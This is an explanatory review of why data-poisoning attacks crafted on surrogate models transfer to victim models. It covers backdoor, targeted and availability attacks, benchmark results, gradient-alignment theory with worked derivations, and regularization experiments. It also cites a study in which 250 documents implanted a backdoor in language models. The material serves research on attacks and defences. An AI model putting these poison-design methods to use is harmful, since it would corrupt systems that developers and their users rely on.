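# Why poisoning attacks transfer between surrogate and victim models

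## Poisoning attacks, surrogate models and what counts as transfer

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. A developer collects inputs with labels (photographs marked "dog" or "truck", emails marked "spam" or "not spam") and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the labels. Someone who can add or alter some of those examples can make the finished model misbehave. According to the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known case was in 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers from fifteen years of such work, most of them about image classifiers.

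Attackers usually control only some of the training data. Someone else later trains the victim model on the poisoned data, with settings the attackers can only guess at. Attackers therefore train or download a surrogate model, design poison that works on it, and release the poison in the hope that it also works on the victim model. If it does, the poison has transferred. Some poisons transfer well and others hardly at all, and researchers disagree about why.

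### Attacks before and after training

Much of the thinking about transfer comes from evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained and fixed. NIST describes attackers who cropped, masked or blurred the images on phishing pages to try to get them past a commercial detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before training is finished, and the damage stays in the model's weights.

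Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary test data. For example, an attacker can send spam padded with many words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it starts to junk real mail and people stop using it. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner that passes every routine check and then classifies one particular bag as safe. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Backdoor attackers need access to both the training data and, later, the input.

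An attacker who controls the labels can easily get a bag past a luggage scanner by adding pictures of it labelled "safe" to the training data. Nearly any network flexible enough to fit that data will learn the false label. Transfer is harder to explain for clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a human checker. For example, an imperceptibly altered picture of a dog, labelled "dog", can make a network classify a particular bird as a dog, and this may work even on a network the attacker has never seen.

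### One problem inside another

The attacker chooses data, and the victim's training then chooses weights. Geiping and colleagues set out a targeted attack as two nested minimizations, which in simpler notation read

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_{w^{*}}(x_{\mathrm{target}}),\,y_{\mathrm{false}}\big),\qquad\text{where } w^{*}\text{ minimizes }\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(f_{w}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which increases as a prediction fits its label worse. The right-hand side is ordinary training on all the images, where $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$ (zero for every image outside the attacker's control). The left-hand side is the attacker's goal of making the trained weights $w^{*}$ give the target image the false label. In an availability attack, the attacker's goal is instead to maximize the loss on clean data. An evasion attack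 has no inner training problem because the weights are fixed during the attack.

For simple classifiers, the effect of a poison point can be calculated fairly directly. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) differentiates that condition to calculate how the weights of a logistic regression shift when a poison point moves. The calculation inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Researchers are still looking for better ways to optimize poisoning attacks even on models this simple, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026).

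Computing poisons exactly is infeasible for neural networks with millions of weights. It would require tracing the effect of each pixel through the whole training run, which *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) put at roughly 100,000 steps in their setting, with numerical error growing along the way. Training also starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so each run ends with different weights and there is no single run to trace. When Huang and colleagues designed poisons on a single surrogate, the poisons fitted that network's weights at that moment in its training and failed to steer freshly started networks. They concluded that an attacker needs a solution that generalizes to new networks more than a perfect solution for one.

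Poisoning therefore requires some transfer, because even an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and entire dataset must design the poison before the victim's weights exist. Practical attacks replace the inner problem with one that takes less compute, and each replacement relies on a guess about what the surrogate and victim have in common.

### How a victim can differ from its surrogate

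NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box in between. In poisoning, gray-box covers many cases. The victim's training data may overlap with the surrogate's or merely resemble it. The two models may have different architectures, and they nearly always start from different random initial weights. The victim may also randomly crop and flip its images during training (augmentation), penalize complicated fits more heavily (regularization), or use a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights, the order of the data or the augmentation. Huang and colleagues also tested a victim they knew almost nothing about, Google's Cloud AutoML service, which hides its architecture and training settings.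 The learning method can differ too, and *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies poisons meant to keep working after a switch from learning with labels to learning without them.

The largest difference is probably how much of the network the victim trains. With a frozen feature extractor, the victim keeps pretrained layers unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on top of them. The attacker may be able to download the same layers. In full fine-tuning, the victim continues training the whole pretrained network, so its layers come to differ from the attacker's copy. When the victim trains from scratch, all the weights start out random, and the poison has to act on features the network hasn't formed yet.

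### How much the attacker may change

Two limits keep experiments comparable, at least in principle. The first is on perturbation size, which is how much each image may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit of 8/255 lets each value in a pixel change by at most 8. The second is the poison budget, which limits how many examples may be altered. It is commonly 1% of the training data, or 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

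Whether 1% is a lot depends on the setting. *SAGE* (2026) cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of certain web-scale image collections by buying expired domains that the collections pointed to. By contrast, *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that availability attacks that use small perturbations generally assume the attacker can alter every training image.

Reporting poison as a percentage of the training data can also mislead. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained a backdoor. The backdoor took hold at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training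 text. The experiments used no surrogate, and the poisoned documents openly paired a trigger with gibberish, so the result applies to subtle image poisons only by analogy. Still, it suggests that poisoning 1% of a small dataset is a different attack from poisoning 1% of a large one.

### Measuring transfer

For targeted attacks the usual measure is the success rate. Huang and colleagues count a success only if the victim assigns the target to the attacker's chosen class, not if it misclassifies the target in some other way. Success on one target or in one training run could be luck, so they designed poisons for ten targets and trained six victims on each set, which gives 60 results. Backdoor experiments measure how often the victim assigns inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class. Demontis and colleagues instead use a continuous measure, the victim's loss on clean data after poisoning.

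An average success rate can hide large differences between individual attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, aiming each at all nine wrong classes and training eight victims per attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The attacker knew the architecture and the training scheme, so none of this spread comes from a mismatched surrogate. Two papers that picked different targets could therefore report different transfer rates for the same poisoning method. In a larger run, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and class because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer, so these pairs would have counted as successes without any poison.

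Researchers measure availability attacks by the victim's accuracy on clean test data, with lower accuracy meaning a stronger attack. Leaving even a small share of the training images clean can raise this accuracy sharply. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports that, with 95% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, three attacks left conventionally trained victims at 76% to 84% accuracy. With 80% poisoned, the victims reached 88% to 91%.

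### The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues

By 2020 nearly every poisoning paper had its own test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) recreated the original experiments for four attacks, then changed one element at a time. Feature collision alters poisons until their representations in a network's inner layers nearly match the target's. Convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisons. The other two are backdoor attacks that keep the labels correct. The figures are success rates in percent over 100 trials.

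| Test set-up in Schwarzschild and colleagues | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| ResNet-18, a common modern network, as victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Feature extractor pretrained on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
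| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

The clean-label backdoor keeps its 86% in the last row because its original test already used different architectures for surrogate and victim. Augmentation and a change of optimizer lowered feature collision from 92% to 51%. The choice of classes also mattered, and flipping the target image horizontally cut feature collision to 7%. With the poisoning budget fixed at 1%, increasing the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images lowered convex polytope from 100% to 26% and raised the clean-label backdoor from 6% to 92%, so which of the two looks stronger depends on the size of the dataset.

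In the third row of the table, feature collision drops to 7% under the tighter cap even though the surrogate and victim are the same network. A low score on an unfamiliar victim may therefore mean either that the poison failed to transfer or that it was too weak to work on any model. Only a test on the surrogate itself can distinguish these explanations.

Their benchmark standardizes most of these choices. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets and the same 8/255 cap on perturbations. In one CIFAR-10 test, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and fits a linear classifier on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the team tests the poisons on that same extractor and on two architectures the attacker has not seen. In the other test, victims of all three architectures train from scratch on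 50,000 images with 500 poisons. A parallel set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 100 trials, the standard error reaches five percentage points, so small differences between attacks are not reliable.

No attack scored highest in every test. The best feature-based attack scored 85% on the known extractor but 8.5% on unseen ones, while the gradient-based poisons of *Witches' Brew* scored highest in the from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, at 26%. Xu and colleagues still build on this benchmark, though it is old for this field, and *SAGE* still uses attacks from these two families as its representative clean-label threats.

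### The rival explanations

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true of the same poison. On one account, poisons transfer when input gradients align, so that the change to a poison point that most raises the attacker's loss on the surrogate also raises it on the victim. Another account emphasizes model complexity, because a strongly regularized surrogate produces more stable attacks and a weakly regularized victim is easier to damage. Geiping and colleagues focus on parameter gradients, arguing that a poison works by moving the victim's weights at each training step as a mislabelled copy of the target would. A fourth view is that the poison depends on a feature extractor that the surrogate and victim share, or nearly share. Huang and colleagues emphasize averaging, since a poison designed against many networks at many stages of training cannot depend on the peculiarities of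 one. Others point to flat regions of the attack loss, where a poison still works when the victim's weights differ somewhat from the surrogate's. Poisons may also carry non-robust features, which are faint patterns that do predict the label and that every model trained on similar data learns. Or they may act as shortcuts, patterns so easy to learn that almost any network relies on them instead of the content of the image.

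## The view that aligned input gradients explain transfer

Demontis and colleagues formalize the gradient-alignment account, using the same geometry for evasion and poisoning. An attacker usually changes the data along the surrogate's input gradient, the direction that most increases the attacker's loss. The damage to the victim depends on how closely the victim's gradient aligns with the surrogate's. The argument is simplest for evasion attacks, where the victim's weights are fixed.

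In their set-up, the attacker knows the input representation (pixels, for example) but cannot query the victim. The attacker collects separate data, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's, and trains the surrogate on it.

### The derivation for evasion attacks

Let $x$ be an input and $\delta$ the attacker's change to it, with length at most $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. Both gradients have one entry per pixel whatever the architecture, so we can compare them even when one model is a neural network and the other is a linear classifier.

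For a small enough change, a straight line approximates the victim's loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\delta^{\top}g.$$

The last term multiplies the change in each pixel by the loss's sensitivity to that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know $g$, and so maximizes $\delta^{\top}\hat g$ instead. Among all changes of length $\varepsilon$, the best one points straight along the surrogate's gradient:

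$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}.$$

Putting this perturbation into the approximation for the victim gives the increase in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A white-box attacker would follow $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the move to an unknown victim.

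Suppose the input has two features and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The victim's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the surrogate's is (4, 3). The attacker changes the input by (0.08, 0.06), which raises the victim's loss by 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Victim's gradient | Surrogate's gradient | Cosine | Loss increase, transferred attack | Loss increase, white-box attack |
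|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the change to the first feature raises the loss by 0.24 and the change to the second lowers it by the same amount, so the two cancel. In the third row, the surrogate's gradient is as well aligned with the victim's as in the first, but the victim is one-fifth as sensitive, so its loss rises only slightly. A surrogate gradient of (−4, −3) would make the attack lower the first victim's loss by 0.48.

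Real images have far more than two features, so even a fairly low cosine can indicate good alignment. Two random directions in a 784-pixel image typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. An alignment of 0.3 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance, and by the formula, a transferred attack would do 30% as much damage as a white-box attack.

The cosine is exact only when the attacker's limit is on the overall length of the change. Under a cap on each pixel, such as the 8/255 common in poisoning experiments, the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full allowance, so only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. With a cap of 0.1 per feature, the surrogate in the first row would do the full white-box damage of 0.7, since all its gradient signs match the victim's. The surrogate in the second row would lower the victim's loss by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues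 note that the definition of alignment depends slightly on the type of limit.

### Victim gradient size, alignment and variance

The formula contains two of the three measures Demontis and colleagues use. They write $S$ for the size of the victim's gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$, and $R$ for the cosine between the two gradients, so $\Delta\ell=\varepsilon SR$.

$S$ depends on the victim alone and limits the damage from any surrogate. Strong regularization tends to make $S$ smaller because the model learns a smoother function. A large $S$, which is common when inputs have many features, also explains how imperceptible perturbations can fool a model. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing $S$ between different learning algorithms. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, is not necessarily easier to attack than a neural network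 just because its input gradients are larger.

$R$ is defined for a pair of models and does allow such comparisons. If one surrogate has an alignment of 0.6 with a given victim and another has 0.3, the theory predicts that attacks from the first will raise the victim's loss twice as much, even if the first is an SVM and the second a neural network. The formula doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients. Similar training data is the obvious candidate, and several of the rival explanations can be read as more specific answers.

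The third measure, $V$, does not come out of the formula. Real attacks take many small steps, climbing the surrogate's loss until they reach a local peak. If the surrogate's loss surface is bumpy, and the bumps move whenever someone retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample of data, the peak may be peculiar to that one surrogate. $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point over training sets $D$ drawn from the same distribution:

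$$V=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat\ell\,]\big)^2.$$

If three retrained surrogates have losses of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 at the same point, the variance is about 0.007. If the losses are 1, 3 and 5, the average is the same but the variance is about 2.7, and an attacker who happened to train the third surrogate would greatly overestimate the attack's effect. The variance $V$, like $S$, can be compared only within one learning algorithm. Complex models tend to have a higher $V$, so the theory predicts that attacks built on simple surrogates should transfer better. Demontis and colleagues' experiments support this prediction more clearly for evasion than for poisoning.

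### How well the theory holds for evasion

*TRS*, a later paper on defending groups of models, bounds the error in the straight-line approximation. It uses a constant $\beta$ for the maximum rate at which a model's input gradient can change as the input moves, so smoother models have a lower $\beta$. The approximation is then off by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. In the example above, a $\beta$ of 10 would allow an error of 0.05, which is small compared with an increase of 0.48. A $\beta$ of 100 would allow an error of 0.5, enough for an attack from the surrogate with zero alignment to do as much damage as predicted for the white-box attack.

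*TRS* (2021) concludes that perpendicular gradients do not rule out transfer unless the models are also smooth. It proves a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound rises with gradient alignment and is tighter for smooth models, but it is conservative because it uses the lowest alignment in the input space. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a similar bound in which both alignment and the surrogate's smoothness help the attacker.

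Alignment remains a standard measure in 2026, and recent evidence for it in evasion is mostly favourable. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies attacks that resize the image while they build the perturbation, which helps with some surrogates and hurts with others. On all eight pairs of surrogate and victim, resizing moved the success rate in the same direction as the average alignment over the attack's steps. The link was much weaker for single images, with a correlation of around 0.22 between alignment and whether resizing changed the outcome. Alignment may thus be a better guide to which surrogate works on average than to which image will fool the victim.

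*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment at the unaltered inputs and damage across its pairs of different models (correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). This is weak evidence against the theory, because the paper attributes the result to an artefact of how its surrogate fitted the data, which had created a difference in damage that gradient directions could not explain. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) objects more generally that the cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, although models built to resist attack effectively ignore many of them.

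### Carrying the derivation over to poisoning

In a poisoning attack, $x$ is a training point and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to it. The loss $L$ is now the victim's loss on clean validation data after the victim has retrained on the altered point. Demontis and colleagues replace the evasion loss with this one, repeat the same steps, and again get $\varepsilon SR$. Both gradients now describe how moving the poison point changes the validation loss.

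That gradient is much harder to calculate, because the poison affects the validation loss by changing the weights. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated it for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. With 100 training images of two handwritten digits, a single optimized poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) sets out the general method, known as implicit differentiation. Let $J$ be the training loss, including any regularization, and $w^{*}$ the weights that minimize it. The starting point, as for logistic regression, is that the parameter gradient is zero at the minimum:

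$$\nabla_w J(w^{*},x)=0.$$

If the poison point moves slightly, the weights must also move to keep this equation true. Differentiating it with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x\nabla_w J+\Big(\frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2 J=0.$$

Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives the gradient the attacker wants:

$$\nabla_x L=-\,(\nabla_x\nabla_w J)\,(\nabla_w^2 J)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L.$$

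The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla_w L$ is the direction of weight change that raises the validation loss fastest. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the training loss curves around the solution. The weights move less in directions where it curves steeply. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reach the same formula and describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. $\nabla_x\nabla_w J$ measures how changing each pixel of the poison changes the training gradient for each weight. The minus sign appears because the weights move to cancel that change. Some models, such as SVMs with non-linear kernels, use training points directly when classifying, so their formula has an extra term for the poison's direct effect on predictions.

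A model with a single weight illustrates all three factors. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of ten numbers, one of which is the poison, by minimizing half the sum of squared distances to them. The Hessian is 10, and $\nabla_x\nabla_w J$ is −1, so moving the poison by 1 moves the weight by 0.1. If the trained weight is 2 and the validation loss is $w^2/2$, then $\nabla_w L=2$ and the full gradient is −(−1) × 1/10 × 2 = 0.2. Moving the poison by 0.1 should raise the validation loss by 0.02, and the actual increase after retraining is 0.02005. Adding a regularization penalty of $5w^2$ doubles the Hessian to 20 and halves the poison's effect on the weight, which is how regularizing a victim reduces $S$.

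Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian, using a logistic regression for classifying handwritten 1s and 7s. Many training images with the same label as the test image made the model worse at classifying it, but without the Hessian, all of them appeared to help. The poison's effect therefore depends on the rest of the training data as well as on its resemblance to the validation images.

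Alignment in evasion is therefore also a different quantity from alignment in poisoning. The evasion gradient measures how a fixed model's loss changes when one image changes. The poisoning gradient measures how the loss on other images changes once the model is trained on the altered image, and it depends on the curvature of that model's training loss. Two models could have similar evasion gradients but very different poisoning gradients.

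### What the poisoning formula assumes

For poisoning too, the theory uses a linear approximation, which requires the changes to be small. The derivation moves one poison point at a time and keeps its label fixed. There is some evidence that this sort of approximation works for simple models. Koh and Liang used a closely related formula to predict how deleting each of the 500 most influential training points would affect a logistic regression model, and the predictions closely matched the results of retraining. There is less reason to trust the approximation when an attacker moves many points a long way.

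The formula also requires a training solution that is well defined and changes smoothly with the data. Regularized logistic regression meets this condition because its training loss has a single minimum. Biggio and colleagues explain that an SVM's solution changes smoothly only while each training point remains on the margin, inside it, or beyond it on the correct side. If the poisoning point moves beyond the margin on the correct side, it stops influencing the classifier and the attack stalls.

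The formula does not strictly require a single minimum. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that it holds locally if the Hessian at the solution is invertible. Large neural networks often don't meet even this condition, because many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. In that case, according to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), differentiating through the training steps gives a version of the same formula plus an extra component in directions where the training loss is flat, so the formula alone no longer determines how far the weights will move.

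The condition that the parameter gradient is zero also requires training to reach the minimum quite precisely, which neural network training rarely does. The alternative is to differentiate through the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this exactly for models with billions of weights. With standard training, though, the gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help optimization, because the outcome of training did not vary smoothly with the data.

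Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the network and its training to make the outcome smoother. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, without a tight cap on the changes, and reduced the modified network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same poisons reduced a standard version's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage transferred to a training procedure whose own gradients would have been little use to the attacker. This fits Demontis and colleagues' idea that smooth surrogates produce better attacks, but it doesn't show that the two networks' gradients were aligned.

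### Why attackers cannot measure alignment

Computing $R$ requires the victim's gradient, which can't be computed without the victim's weights. Demontis and colleagues could measure alignment because they trained both models themselves. They acknowledge that an attacker without access to the victim cannot measure it directly.

In evasion, an attacker who could query the victim and see its scores could partly solve the problem by changing one pixel at a time and estimating the gradient from how the scores change. The equivalent in poisoning would be to change one pixel of a training image, have the victim retrain, and measure its loss on clean data. For a single 784-pixel poison, that would take 785 training runs. There is also no victim gradient to estimate until the poison is finished.

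The attacker cannot measure $S$, for the same reason. They can estimate only $V$, by retraining the surrogate on several samples of data and comparing the losses. An attacker could also train several different surrogates and measure how well they align with one another, but that helps only if the victim resembles them. In practice, applying the theory requires a property of the victim that the attacker can guess, and Demontis and colleagues propose how strongly its owner regularized it.

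## How regularization of surrogate and victim affects transfer in linear and kernel classifiers

Regularization usually penalizes the squared size of a model's weights. A stronger penalty lowers the model's complexity, so it fits its training data less exactly. Demontis and colleagues varied the strength of regularization in both surrogates and victims and measured how well availability attacks transferred. Weakly regularized victims suffered more damage, and the best surrogate was usually one regularized about as strongly as the victim.

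### The digit and face experiments

In the main experiment, classifiers learn to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The attacker adds up to 125 poisons to 500 clean training images, or up to 20% of the resulting training set, which is far more than the 1% common in image benchmarks. The attacker adjusts each poison to raise the loss on 1,000 validation images. The reported result is the victim's error on another 1,000 images, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

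| Classifier | Role | Strongly regularized version | Weakly regularized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Surrogate and victim | C = 0.01 | C = 100 |
| Logistic regression | Surrogate and victim | C = 0.01 | C = 10 |
| Ridge classifier | Surrogate and victim | α = 100 | α = 10 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Surrogate and victim | C = 1 | C = 100 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | Victim only | At most 6 levels per tree | No depth limit |
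| Neural network, two hidden layers | Victim only | Weight penalty of 0.01 | No penalty |

C is the weight on fitting the data and α is the weight on the penalty, so regularization is strong when C is small or α is large. A ridge classifier fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. The RBF kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries by comparing each input with the training points. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The victims also included one version of a convolutional network.

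Random forests could not be surrogates because the attack needs gradients and decision trees have none. Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem at the time.

The second experiment uses photographs of six famous people, and the classifier has to distinguish one of them from the other five. The training, validation and test sets have 300 images each. The models are the same as in the first experiment, except for a few settings.

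### Weakly regularized victims suffer more damage

When the attacker designed poisons directly on the victim, the weakly regularized version of each algorithm was more vulnerable and had larger input gradients (the measure $S$). With 5% poison, the difference was statistically significant for all four algorithms on digits and for all but logistic regression (p = 0.10) on faces.

These tests count how many of the ten splits showed the expected difference. Nine out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.02 and eight gives about 0.11, so only a very consistent difference can reach significance. The splits also overlap, since each face split uses 900 of the same 1,288 photographs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

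As in the earlier example of averaging ten numbers, regularization limits how far a poison can move the weights. But this doesn't guarantee that the victim's loss becomes less sensitive to the poison. Consider a ridge model with a single weight $w$, which predicts the label as $w$ times the input. It has ten clean training points, all with input 1 and label 1, and one poison with input $x$ and label −1. Minimizing half the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda w^2/2$ gives

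$$w=\frac{10-x}{10+x^2+\lambda},\qquad \frac{dw}{dx}=-\frac{(10+x^2+\lambda)+2x(10-x)}{(10+x^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

Suppose the poison is at $x=1$. Without regularization, $dw/dx$ is −29/121, or −0.240. With $\lambda=10$ it is −39/441, or −0.088, so the poison has lost almost two-thirds of its influence on the weight. The attacker, however, wants to raise the loss on clean data. For half the squared error at the clean point (1, 1), the chain rule gives

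$$\frac{dL}{dx}=(w-1)\,\frac{dw}{dx}.$$

This gradient rises from 0.044 to 0.051 when $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 10. The table adds two other values of $\lambda$.

| λ | Prediction for the clean point, no poison | Prediction with the poison at x = 1 | Size of dw/dx | Gradient of the clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.240 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.147 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
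| 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With $\lambda=10$ the model underfits, predicting only 0.5 for the clean point even without poison. Squared error gets steeper further from the right answer, so each small shift in the weight now raises the loss more. At $\lambda=100$ the gradient becomes small, but by then the model is nearly useless.

Comparing a victim that fits well with one that underfits therefore mixes two effects. To isolate the effect of regularization on the poison, we should compare victims with similar accuracy on clean data. Accuracy is still a coarse check, because all four models in the table give the clean point the correct sign and so have the same accuracy despite very different losses. Demontis and colleagues chose their evasion models to have similar test accuracies. They don't describe doing so for poisoning, although they report each victim's error without poison.

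In a better-controlled backdoor experiment, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021, *Backdoor Learning Curves*) trained linear and RBF classifiers on 1,500 images from two classes, with triggers and false labels on 10% of the images. They gradually increased the weight of the poisoned images in the training loss and tracked how quickly each classifier learned the backdoor. Strongly regularized classifiers learned it more slowly. With some settings, accuracy on clean images stayed high and the backdoor mostly failed, but fewer settings achieved this when the triggers were larger or more visible.

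Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for either 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the data), treating longer training as an increase in complexity. With 5% poison, the backdoor's success rate rose from 41.6% at 10 epochs to 52.6% at 50. Underfitting is unlikely to explain this difference, because clean accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 97.4%. The triggers did not depend on a surrogate, so these experiments are evidence only about victims.

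### Regularization helps less against many poisons

The protection also depends on the number of poisons. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel ridge regression, which combines the ridge penalty with a kernel such as the RBF. If $m$ poisons are near-copies of one another and dominate the prediction near the trigger, they shift that prediction in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+km},$$

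where $n$ is the number of training points and $k$ is the kernel's measure of a poison's similarity to itself (1 for the RBF kernel). When $m$ is small, $n\lambda$ dominates the denominator and stronger regularization weakens the attack. When $m$ is large, the expression approaches $1/k$ whatever the value of $\lambda$.

With 10,000 training points and $k=1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the effect of ten poisons from 0.50 to 0.09, but that of 1,000 poisons only from 0.99 to 0.91. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) finds a similar result when modeling regression on random data. The victim's input gradient points less towards the poison pattern as regularization increases, but the proportion of poisoned data matters far more.

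Granziol also studies a penalty on the size of the input gradients. The penalty weakens backdoors, but it provably makes the model fit its training data less well. In the paper's experiments with deep networks, a stronger penalty always lowered performance on clean test data.

### Surrogates that match the victim

In the transfer experiments on digits, poisons generally did the most damage when the surrogate and victim had similar levels of regularization. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to alignment, since models with similar regularization tend to have similar poisoning gradients and share local peaks in the attacker's loss. Across pairs of models, higher alignment was correlated with poisons that looked more like those designed directly on the victim and that caused a larger share of the error a white-box attack would cause.

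In a few cases, poisons designed on the surrogate did more damage to the victim than poisons designed on the victim itself. The linear formula doesn't allow this, but over many steps a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a higher peak of the victim's loss.

Strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception to the matching rule. Their poisons seemed to work better on linear victims whether or not the surrogate and victim matched. This is closer to the pattern for evasion, where strongly regularized surrogates were the best on average for every algorithm tested, on both digits and Android malware. They remained good even when trained on a fifth of the data.

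For evasion, the theory predicted that simple surrogates would transfer better because their loss variance $V$ is lower. In poisoning, $V$ mattered much less. For both kinds of SVM, the weakly regularized surrogates had a higher $V$ but transferred better on average. Demontis and colleagues explain that the poisoning loss is fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more. They don't say why the loss is stable. One plausible reason is that it averages over many validation images, so bumps in the loss for individual images partly cancel, whereas an evasion attack increases the loss on a single image.

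On faces, strongly and weakly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly in average transfer, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75. Demontis and colleagues suspect that the training sets were too small. Because the test averages over all the victims, it provides little evidence for or against matching the surrogate's regularization to the victim's. If each surrogate works best on victims with similar regularization, strongly and weakly regularized surrogates could easily have the same average.

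Demontis and colleagues mention existing techniques for inferring regularization strength from a trained model, which attackers could use to match the surrogate's regularization to the victim's. These techniques would presumably require an earlier version of the victim.

### Random forests and neural networks resisted some poisons

Random forests were fairly robust to all the poisons. Neural networks resisted the poisons made on strongly regularized linear surrogates, which were visibly distorted digits. The digits poisoned using weakly regularized SVMs had barely changed. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and neural networks have enough capacity to fit a few odd-looking images without changing how they classify the rest. A linear classifier has to tilt its only boundary to accommodate an outlier.

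If this is right, among victims trained with the same algorithm, more complex ones are easier to damage, but a very flexible model may be able to isolate a crude poison.

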